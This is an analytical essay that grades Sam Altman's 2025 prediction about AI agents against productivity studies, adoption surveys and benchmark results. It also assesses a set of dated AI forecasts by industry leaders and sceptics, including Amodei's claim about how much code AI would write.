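Software companies should be the easiest place to find an effect, because coding agents were the most capable and their users leave detailed records. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, covers several attempts to measure one. Anthropic reported that its engineers felt much more productive and completed more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) a day. But Anthropic sells the agent, and the number of pull requests is a poor measure of output, since a programmer can split one large change into three small ones.

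The review also describes DORA's 2025 study of software teams, which combined a survey with activity data from the company Faros AI. Most people felt AI had boosted their work, but the time their colleagues took to review changes rose steeply. If programmers write code faster but it waits longer for review, their company may release no more software than before.

Looking beyond software, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a US Census Bureau survey that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. It found that firms that used AI more broadly also tended to perform better. AI may have raised their output, but firms that are doing well also have more money to spend on AI, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. The survey also covers all types of AI, and most of the use it recorded did not involve agents.

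Economists who have reviewed the evidence are cautious. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running survey of studies, says it is too early for the effects of tools such as Claude Code to appear in productivity data. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that time saved on single tasks does not automatically become a measurable gain for the firm. IT Brief UK reports that only 39% of McKinsey's respondents saw any effect of AI on their company's operating profit, and most of those put it below 5% of that profit.

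None of this work contains an independent comparison showing that agents changed even one company's output by 5% in 2025, and reading B requires three such companies. Reading B is therefore graded false, with about 85% confidence. The other 15% allows mainly for a good study that few people have noticed or that has yet to appear. Grading reading B false puts Altman's Brier score between 0.04 and 0.36.

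Agents probably did change output at three companies, though nobody measured it. There are millions of companies, and a software firm with five programmers could get 5% more done if one of them found that Claude Code suited his work. Someone who grades what probably happened, instead of what researchers have shown, could therefore call reading B true. The stricter grade is still better, because it would be almost impossible to fail a test that accepts unmeasured gains at unknown firms. Such gains also fit poorly with the prediction's wording, which is about agents that "materially change the output of companies".

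### Reading C: agents do so across many firms and occupations

Reading C is true only if at least 10% of companies say that agents changed their output by 5% or more. No national survey asked this question in 2025, so a judge has to start from how many companies used AI at all.

The best source on how many US firms use AI is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples businesses of every size. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, puts the share at about 18% at the end of 2025. The survey's figure for September was only 10%, according to EIG, an American think tank. Most of the difference probably comes from a change in the survey's wording. Until November, the bureau asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services. It then began asking about use in any business function, including writing advertisements and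 sorting invoices.

Other surveys give much higher numbers because they count workers instead of firms. Allen cites one in which 41% of workers used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) for their jobs, though only 12% used it daily. In another, 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Large firms use AI more than small ones and employ far more people, which makes the share of workers higher than the share of firms. Reading C is about companies, most of which are small.

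The 18% includes every kind of AI, and only some of those firms used agents. There are two rough ways to estimate how many.

- In McKinsey's survey, 88% of organisations used AI and 23% were scaling agents, which is about a quarter of the users. A quarter of 18% is between 4% and 5% of firms.
- Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms with AI used it only to help people with their existing tasks. The other 34% used it to take over tasks or create new ones, as an agent would. That is about 6% of all firms.

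Both estimates could be wrong. McKinsey's respondents are not a representative sample of companies, and some firms may say that an agent "helps" an employee when it does most of the work. But both numbers are below 10% even without requiring that the agents changed output. Even if every firm with an agent had seen a large change, reading C would probably still fail.

The details of how firms used AI make it even less likely. Among workers who used generative AI, the most common use was writing or editing, at 85% of cases, which doesn't need an agent. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. Bonney and colleagues found that only 2% reported cutting jobs. A firm's output can change without its employment changing, but if agents had changed what a tenth of all companies produce, more than 2% of firms would probably have changed how many people they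 employ.

The survey ran a few weeks into 2026, which could only have made adoption look slightly higher. Reading C is about 98% likely to be false.

### Why the commentators disagreed

At the start of January 2026, Newport wrote that "none of that ended up happening". He was judging Altman's sentence along with Weil's remarks and Benioff's talk of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars, and he argued that nothing like Claude Code had arrived for other types of work. His interpretation is close to reading C, and on that reading he is right.

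Newport also calls the coding agents "impressively adept", and when dated correctly, they support reading A. Newport's own test is whether a manager can assign projects to an agent much as to an employee. By the end of 2025, software managers could do this with some projects, but managers in almost all other departments could not.

In June 2025, Altman claimed that agents capable of "real cognitive work" had arrived. He based this on their ability to write computer code, and Newport would agree that they can. They differ over whether programming is representative of work in general. In February, Altman had suggested that his readers imagine similar agents in every field of knowledge work. The results from TheAgentCompany support Newport on this point, because agents that could program still struggled with spreadsheets and office chat.

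Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, told Newport that companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools" and that the underlying technology would never deliver on the promises. His description of the tools fits the results on the freelance projects well. One year of weak results can't confirm his prediction, though, because it has no end date. The Remote Labor Index also contains some evidence against it, since newer models generally came closer than older ones to completing the projects, even when both failed.

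Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, took a position between the two. Newport reports that he said on a podcast that the industry had been making "overpredictions" and that the period was better described as the "Decade of the Agent". He was disputing the date, and could accept that some firms were already using agents while expecting most of the change to take years. Of the three critics' views, his best fits the prediction's grades, which are true for a handful of firms, unproven for their output and false for the economy.

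City AM concluded that the technology was ready but most organisations weren't ready to use it. This is plausible for coding agents, which many firms had barely begun to use. But it doesn't explain the results on freelance projects, where the best agent failed 97.5% of the time even though agents had the brief and all the files they needed, and didn't have to deal with old software or cautious managers.

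## Measuring how late the prediction was

A forecast that misses its deadline can come true a few months later or a generation later, and an employer would plan very differently for the two. The delay is the time from the deadline, 31 December 2025, to the first day that events meet the same resolution criterion. If events haven't met it yet, a judge can give only a minimum delay, which was just over nine months in early October 2026.

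There is no delay to measure under Reading A, because some firms had very probably given agents real work before the deadline. Readings B and C are about output, and software is again the first place to look for a change.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of accepted pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

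In early 2025 the average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, so the company reached its target two months before its deadline. By then it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, up from almost none before the announcement.

Some of that growth might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting Cursor or Claude Code, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came when a developer started using the tools, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the gain at 14% and 18%, but neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers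 think these methods underestimate AI's effect because they treat the company's rapid growth in early 2026 as a general trend. AI probably raised the number of pull requests, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller changes. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of pull requests that added features or fixed bugs grew faster than the total. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks are good evidence against gaming, but He and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show what the extra code was worth.

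Human reviewers had trouble keeping up as the number of pull requests roughly tripled and the number of reviewers grew by only half. By the end, humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewed 84%. The proportion of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat, so quality didn't suddenly collapse, though that measure wouldn't capture code that is merely hard to maintain.

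Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 repositories belonging to AI developers and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests, up from none in early 2024. The true share must be higher, since much AI use leaves no trace. Humans reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of about eight percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

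The tools were cheap for what they did. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request in April 2026. These figures exclude other tools and people's time, but the spending was still small compared with an engineer's salary.

Few companies should expect the same result. This company set no limits on AI spending, encouraged experiments and had a lot of recent code. In repositories created since 2022, starting to use AI raised output by 44%. In older ones the estimate was 12%, and the true effect could easily be zero. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, and a bank with thirty-year-old software would probably gain much less.

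### How much of the extra code became a product

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers beyond the pull request. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The table gives its estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

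| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but put out 30% more releases, which are versions of the software packaged for people to use.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one ingredient can make up for a shortage of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights would be

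*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *X* is the amount of code, *H* is human effort and *Y* is finished work. (The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25.) If *X* and *H* both start at 1, *Y* is also 1. Doubling the code raises *Y* to 1.21. Multiplying the code by ten raises it to 1.26, and that is practically the ceiling, because even unlimited code adds almost nothing more until people put in more effort too.

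Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four marketplaces and found a sharp rise from mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, a milder one in Google Play and little change on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of them had hardly any users. These applications may be poor products, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

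Whether agents "materially change the output of companies" depends heavily on which stage of this chain counts as output. Commits and pull requests are work in progress, so a company can produce more of them without releasing more software. Releases are a more reasonable measure, and a 30% rise in them is material. Autocomplete, which is not an agent, raised releases by 10% on its own, so agents account for a rise of about 18% (1.30 ÷ 1.10).

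That is the best evidence so far for reading B, but it describes developers, many of whom may not work for a company that sells software. Marketplaces such as the App Store also leave out software that firms commission for themselves or sell to other businesses, such as a better payroll system, even though it is real output.

### Other occupations

Coding agents have started to reach people who write code as a small part of another job, such as social scientists who write programs to analyse their data. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that, of 1,260 social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026, 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Social scientists have suitable tasks and a good deal of freedom over how they work, so take-up in most offices was probably lower.

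The Remote Labor Index allows a direct comparison with 2025 for work that isn't programming. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of its freelance projects to a professional standard. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports new scores of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 of 240 projects) for Anthropic's Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the top score as 16.1% and dates it to July 2026.

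Part of the improvement comes from a better set-up. The testers gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, against $50 for the others. If every attempt used the full $150, a client would spend about $950 for each acceptable result, while the median project in the index cost $200 when a human did it. Actual spending was lower, because the testers set the limit high enough that most projects stayed under it, but the agents were not clearly cheaper than humans even before the cost of checking their work.

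Checking the work is also getting harder. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a malformed 3D model, and only someone who opened the model would have noticed the problem. The testers built an AI judge to replace their human evaluators, and it passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as the humans did.

The odds of success (successes per failure) rose from 0.026 to 0.19 in about eight months, a factor of seven. If they kept growing at that rate, agents would succeed on half of the projects around the beginning of 2027. That date could be off by a year or more, because it is extrapolated from only two measurements, made under different test conditions. METR's time horizon method can't give a better estimate, because agents did no worse on the projects that took the professional longer, and the method assumes that they would.

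Even a score of 50% wouldn't mean that agents could do half of all remote jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index and two similar tests and concluded that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained to represent whole professions. Freelance projects are the part of office work that a firm has already been able to describe in writing and give to an outsider.

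Businesses were using more agents, but most did not report a financial result. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of large firms were scaling agents, while 37% of respondents reported any effect on profit, about the same as the 39% a year earlier. If agents had changed what many companies produce, more of those companies should have noticed it in their accounts, although agents can raise a firm's output without raising its profit, for example if the gains go toward lower prices or paying for the agents. Among American firms of all sizes, the share using any kind of AI rose from about 18% at the end of 2025 to 22% in 2026, according to the Census Bureau.

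### Jobs

Much of the argument in 2026 about whether agents had arrived was about layoffs, though Altman's sentence didn't mention employment. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that American companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of the year. Those cuts amount to less than 0.1% of American jobs.

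The count relies on what companies choose to say. Some may not mention AI, and others may blame it because it sounds better than falling sales. Fortune reported in February 2026 that Altman himself had accused some companies of "AI washing", or blaming unrelated layoffs on AI. A layoff can also be connected with AI even if no agent has taken over the work. Thubron notes in *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong* that some technology firms were cutting staff to pay for AI infrastructure.

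Altman went further in a CNBC interview. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More* reports that he said the companies he knows that have adopted AI the most are also hiring the most. This may be true, but growing companies have money for both new staff and new software, and Altman mostly knows growing companies. Neither the hiring he describes nor the layoff announcements can show whether agents changed what a company produces.

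### Altman's own grades

Altman assessed his predictions twice in 2026. At a conference in Sydney on 26 May, he said that he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) shows that he meant predictions made when ChatGPT launched in 2022. He wasn't assessing his sentence about agents, although it too was more accurate about capability than about impact.

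The second occasion was a podcast with David Senra on 23 August. Altman had expected AI to disrupt businesses soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023. He now said that "the economy just has so much inertia", because people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way, and that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* notes that he didn't say how far off the timelines were or which OpenAI forecasts he meant.

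The admission deserves some weight because it came from someone with an interest in being right, but it was also convenient. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would rather hear that the technology works but customers are slow than that the technology doesn't work yet. Fortune (2026) noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had softened his warnings about jobs around the same time.

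Inertia is also only part of the explanation. It can explain why a firm ignores a good coding agent, but not why a freelance client rejects a clumsy 3D model, and the best agent still failed on 84% of the freelance projects. Altman partly conceded this in the same podcast. He said all the technological pieces existed but nobody had yet built the product that would change how people use computers, and he called this "mostly a product failure".

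His own habits are a small example of both problems. He told the Sydney audience that he had let an AI answer his messages, then resumed answering some himself because people care about hearing from a person. In August he said he still scrolled through his inbox looking for the least painful message, even though he had a better way to do it.

### The delay for each reading

| Reading | Where it holds in October 2026 | Delay |
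|---|---|---|
| A: some firms assign real work to agents | Software teams, and some customer service and office work | None |
| B: agents measurably change output at some firms | Probably at many software firms, but without the three independent comparisons that the criterion requires | More than nine months so far, though later studies of 2025 could reduce it to zero |
| C: agents do so across many firms and occupations | Nowhere | More than nine months so far, and probably two to ten years in the end |

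For reading B, the company that He and colleagues studied is the strongest candidate. Their month-by-month estimates show developers producing about 1.5 times their earlier output three months after they started using AI, and most took up Claude Code after the June 2025 announcement. If pull requests counted as output, the company would have passed the 5% threshold before Altman's deadline. But the criterion requires three companies, and it would exclude this one as a seller of agents if any of the AI features in its products is an agent. The same goes for a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers that He and colleagues cite, which found about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when an engineer used AI most.

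Two or three good studies of what software firms produced in 2025 could still change the prediction's grade from false to true, which would mean it came true on time. No other field is as likely to change the grade, and the scores on freelance work suggest that the prediction will take longer to come true outside software.

For reading C, applying the two methods used for 2025 to the new figure of 22% puts the share of American firms with agents at about 6% to 7%. That is still below the required 10%, and only some of those firms will have seen their output change enough to count.

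A rough calculation gives a wide range of dates for reading C. It assumes that the share of firms using AI keeps rising by six percentage points a year, about its recent pace. If two-thirds of those firms come to run agents and half of the firms with agents see a large enough change, reading C comes true when 30% of firms use AI, around the end of 2027. That would make Altman's prediction two years late. If only a third run agents and 37% of those see the change, reading C requires about 80% of firms to use AI, which would happen in 2036 and make the prediction ten years late.

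## Checking the record of the people who make the predictions

A researcher checking whether AI leaders usually predict dates that are too early has to collect many dated predictions, and how she collects them can determine the result before she grades any. If she searches for AI predictions that Elon Musk got wrong, she will conclude that he is always wrong.

### Collecting the predictions

Jessica Taylor, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, compiles a list of predictions each year. She explains in *2023 in AI predictions* that when she comes across a prediction, she sets an email reminder to check it at its deadline. This means she chooses each prediction before anyone knows the outcome, and she keeps the original wording.

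In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025. She judged that nine overestimated AI, one underestimated it, one was correct and one was partly correct. Some of the nine were close. One commentator expected a freely downloadable model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the third quarter, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released one of similar quality in the fourth. Others were far off. One forecast was a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, but the best score was 37.2%.

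Taylor calls her list a convenience sample, meaning it contains whatever she happened to see. She also warns of a selection effect, since people who make striking predictions about next year tend to expect a lot from it.

This effect can be large even if forecasters as a group are unbiased. Suppose eleven people predict when the first AI system will be able to do an accountant's whole job, each naming a different year from 2025 to 2035. If it arrives in 2030, their average is exactly right. But at the end of 2027, a judge can grade only the three who said 2025, 2026 and 2027, and all three were too early.

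Readers complained about this in 2023, and Taylor added some long forecasts, including the economist Robin Hanson's forecast that AI will take "centuries" to beat people at almost every task. The additions made the list more balanced but hardly affect the grades, because a forecast like Hanson's could be proven wrong next year but won't be confirmed in the lifetime of anyone alive today.

A better method is to grade every prediction in one document. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a scenario describing each year up to 2026. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), another writer graded all 35 of the scenario's predictions for 2022 to 2024. The yearly grades add up to 19 correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct and seven wrong. The share of fully correct predictions fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when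 a forecaster looks further ahead.

Kokotajlo expected fast progress, like most of the people on Taylor's list, but his record is much better than theirs. This may be partly because his scenario includes many modest predictions that nobody would have repeated on social media. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because people are more likely to grade an old scenario if it already looks accurate.

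A forecaster's record should include dull predictions. *Grading my 2024 AI predictions* covers every 2024 prediction in a document from the start of that year. One correct prediction was that AI assistants would still be too unreliable to use a web browser unsupervised for more than 30 seconds. This was a good prediction about agents, but it would never have made a headline. Dull predictions can also be wrong. Taylor's list includes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that a one-gigawatt data centre would very likely be fully operational before mid-2026. He narrowly missed, as the research group Epoch AI put the largest data centre in operation at about 946 megawatts in September 2026.

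The grading scale also has to be fixed in advance. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) used school grades and gave a B+ to the prediction that AI would reach expert level on a mathematics benchmark in 2023. The best score that year was 84.3%, against about 90% for an expert, so the prediction was wrong. A judge who wants to give credit for coming close should record the delay separately.

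Claims of past success need the same documentation. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei recalled that around 2019 he and his colleagues had expected AI models to earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years. Both happened, but someone assessing his record can credit him only if they find those predictions in a document from the time, along with his other predictions from that period.

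### Ten dated claims

The ten claims below are also a convenience sample, since most of them are well known. Amodei's claims come from the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

| Speaker and date | Source | Claim | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2022 | His public statement | The fusion company Helion is on pace for net energy in 2024 | A Helion machine produces more energy than it uses by the end of 2024 | False |
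| Taylor, 2023 | *2023 in AI predictions* | The best language model "will probably not solve" four of eight puzzles by the end of 2024 | Fewer than four solved | False |
| Musk, 2024 | *2025 in AI predictions* | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | One system at least matches the best person at nearly all mental work by the end of 2025 | False |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | *2025 in AI predictions* | "No single system will solve more than 4" of a set of hard tasks by the end of 2025 | Four or fewer solved | True |
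| Amodei, March 2025 | Council on Foreign Relations | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | 90% of the lines added to Anthropic's shared code by September 2025 | False |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Council on Foreign Relations | In twelve months, AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | At least 98% of the same lines by March 2026 | Probably false |
| Mark Zuckerberg, April 2025 | *2025 in AI predictions* | In 12 to 18 months, AI writes "most of the code" for certain projects at Meta | More than half of the lines by October 2026 | Probably true, without a count |
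| Altman, June 2025 | Altman's blog | 2026 "will likely see" systems that "can figure out novel insights" | A system produces a new result that others can verify by the end of 2026 | True in mathematics |
| Julian Schrittwieser, 2025 | *2025 in AI predictions* | Models can work alone for eight hours by mid-2026 | A 50% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks | True |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Its public goal | An automated research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI's own definition | Met, according to OpenAI |

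Four of the five false or probably false claims were too optimistic about technology, and the fifth was too pessimistic. The claims with deadlines in 2026 did better than those with earlier deadlines. Most of the successful claims are about what AI can do, and none is about a change in what companies produce or whom they employ. Ten hand-picked claims can't establish a pattern, but these results are consistent with the grades for Altman's prediction about agents.

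### What "90% of the code" measures

Amodei's claim about code is the most disputed of the ten. He said "the code" without specifying whose, and the press immediately broadened the claim. Fortune (2025) reported that AI would be writing 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption left out the "may" in his twelve-month claim.

If he meant all the code in the world, he was far off. In September 2025 The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40% of all code, and 20% to 25% of the code that reached finished products. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the true figure would have to be more than twice Claude's estimate for the prediction to be right.

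The criterion in the table is easier to meet because it covers only Anthropic. A month later, in an interview with Marc Benioff of Salesforce, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true of many teams but "not uniformly".

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes even that. The AI safety non-profit drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees and estimated that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code, meaning code added to the company's shared files. Only a minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share might be close to 90% if one also counted scripts that were run once and thrown away.

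Both numbers could be right. Suppose a programmer merges 1,000 lines in a week, 500 of them written by AI, and also has AI write 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts to check her data. AI wrote 50% of her merged code and 90% of all her code (4,500 lines out of 5,000). Redwood argues that most people who hear the claim think of something closer to the share of merged code, and that is the fairer reading.

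In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, according to Fortune (2026). He said he had not edited code by hand for over two months. But in *When AI builds itself*, published that June, Anthropic put the share of merged code that Claude wrote in May at "over 80%". If the share had passed 90%, Anthropic would probably have said so. On this measure the prediction was probably at least eight months late, and Cherny's number was probably too high or measured something else.

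Redwood also estimated how wrong Amodei was. "Three to six months" suggests he thought his prediction was about equally likely to come true before or after 4.5 months, and Redwood took this to imply a 65% chance that it would come true within six months. Because it didn't, his Brier score would be 0.65² = 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

A second way to compare two forecasters is to divide the probability one gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave, then take the base-2 logarithm to get a score in bits. Amodei's implied chance of a miss was 35%, so a critic who had given it 72% would have beaten him by log₂(0.72/0.35), or about one bit. Redwood's writer guessed that if he had published a forecast himself, he would have won by slightly more than one bit. Even a critic who was certain of the miss would have won by only 1.5 bits, so one error of this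 size should change a reader's opinion of Amodei only moderately.

The number would have been hard to interpret even if he had been right, because AI can easily produce a lot of code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Redwood guessed that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code would get less than twice as much done. That fits the later finding by Demirer and colleagues that a very large increase in code led to only 30% more releases.

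### The other verdicts

Taylor grades Musk's claim "mostly false" and notes that it is hard to judge because AI's abilities are uneven. A system can beat almost everyone at competition mathematics and still be unable to use a drop-down menu reliably. But Musk's "any single human" is a very high standard, and no system met it in 2025. That year he predicted that AI would "for sure" be smarter than any human at anything by the following year.

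Altman's claim about Helion is useful because it has nothing to do with software. Altman, a major investor in the company, said it was on pace to produce net energy in 2024, but it had not done so by the end of that year. The claim could have been true when he made it, since a project can be on pace in 2022 and fall behind in 2023, but people who heard it would have expected net energy in 2024.

His claim about novel insights has done much better. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs might contain errors, and a computer check can't show whether a theorem is new or interesting. But with this many results, it would be surprising if none were both new and correct.

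The prediction may have come true early. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded in October 2025, Altman said GPT-5 was already showing a "glimmer" of new science.

Outside mathematics, it can be hard to tell who had the insight behind a discovery. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

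OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defined the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. That may be acceptable for an intern, but OpenAI wrote the definition and ran the tests, so an outside group would have to repeat the tests before a judge could mark the claim true without qualification.

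Zuckerberg's prediction is also hard to check without Meta's help. He excluded autocomplete, so only code that an agent wrote should count. A software company studied by He et al. was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored by April 2026, and Meta's AI teams are unlikely to have been below half by October. METR's measurements can settle the claim made by Schrittwieser, an AI researcher. METR estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, months before his deadline, though only at a 50% success rate.

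### Sceptics

Marcus's prediction was about ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on, ranging from answering questions about a new novel to writing a book that could win a Pulitzer Prize. Taylor thought AI could perhaps do the reading task by the end of 2025, but certainly not four of the ten, so Marcus was right.

Marcus's prediction was also fairly safe. Several of the tasks would be beyond nearly every human, so many people who expect fast progress would have agreed with him. A forecaster can build a perfect record from predictions this safe, so Marcus deserves more credit for a prediction that optimists would have bet against.

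Taylor's own sceptical prediction was riskier, and it failed. In late 2023 she had eight puzzles of a kind that people find easy and language models found hard. A typical one asks for coloured stones on a grid, with exactly one row and one column each in a single colour. She kept seven of the eight offline so that no model could train on them, and wrote that the best model would probably solve fewer than four by the end of 2024. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made up a similar puzzle with letters on a grid and gave a 70% chance that a model could solve it by then. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, solved seven of Taylor's eight.

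She also underestimated models on another puzzle. In 2023 she asked for a 20-word sequence with certain repetitions, and predicted that by July 2025 models might solve it but would still fail at something similar that was easy for people. When she graded this prediction as false, she wrote that she had underestimated progress, "especially from reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer.

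Some sceptics have also bet money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes a man named Charles who bet that Anthropic's annualised revenue would not grow tenfold in 2026. He became certain he had lost, but after Anthropic's slower third quarter he put his chance of winning at about 30%.

### Claims that are still open

Several claims can't be graded yet, and a judge should write their criteria now.

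- Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" in "late 2026 or early 2027". It listed what they would do: match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, use any software a person uses, work alone for up to weeks and operate equipment in the physical world. A system that fails at any of these would not count.
- At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave models of roughly this kind two, three or "maybe four" years, with 70% or 80% confidence. The latest date is therefore March 2029, and because he gave a probability, a judge can score him without guessing.
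- OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A reasonable criterion is that the system chooses a research question, does the work and writes a paper that independent experts accept, without human help.
- Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen in October 2025 that AI would do 85% of the running of a significant division of OpenAI within "some small single-digit number of years". Three years would make the deadline October 2028, but he could reasonably claim four.
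- Marcus predicted that household robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product". A sales threshold, such as 10,000 robots at work in homes, would settle it.
- Taylor G. Lunt, another sceptic on Taylor's list, predicted that AI would not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. "Substantially" needs a number, and 50% more releases per developer would be a fair one.

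Anthropic has since used a vaguer date. Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public* reports that, in its filing for a share sale in October 2026, the company said AI fitting nearly the same description would "become widely available within a few years". This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier forecast, because a system can exist for a while before it is widely available. But a reader who saw only the filing would not expect such a system by early 2027.

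### What leaders gain from an early date

AI companies need enormous amounts of money, and investors pay more for a company whose technology is about to change the economy. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, had raised $75 billion in June. Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* reports that Anthropic predicted in its prospectus that AI will transform every sector of the economy more than electricity or the internet did, but gave no year.

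Early dates may also help with hiring, since ambitious researchers want to work where a breakthrough seems close. Altman told Cowen that he asks job candidates how they use AI, and likes those who have thought seriously about how their working day will look in three years. Hiring this way affects the company's forecasts, because it will employ many people who sincerely expect rapid change, and its leaders will hear mostly from them.

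Forecasters can get publicity with almost no effort. News outlets worldwide covered Amodei's two sentences about code in March 2025, but probably few of the people who read that coverage went on to read Redwood's assessment in October.

But hype doesn't explain everything these leaders say. Two weeks after predicting that agents might join the workforce, Altman told his followers to cut their expectations "100x". Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, explains that Altman was responding to rumours that OpenAI had secretly built artificial general intelligence. If he had only wanted excitement, he could have kept quiet. But he also had a selfish reason to speak, because customers who expect too much are hard to please with an ordinary product.

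### What the law allows

American law gives some companies a "safe harbour" for forecasts, under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Without it, investors could sue whenever a company's share price fell after a forecast failed, and companies might stop making forecasts at all. The Act protects a company in either of two situations:

- The company identified the statement as a forecast and described the important things that could make it wrong.
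- The investor can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false.

This is why executives of listed companies begin calls with investors by reading a warning about "forward-looking statements". The protection applies to lawsuits by investors, but the government can still act against fraud.

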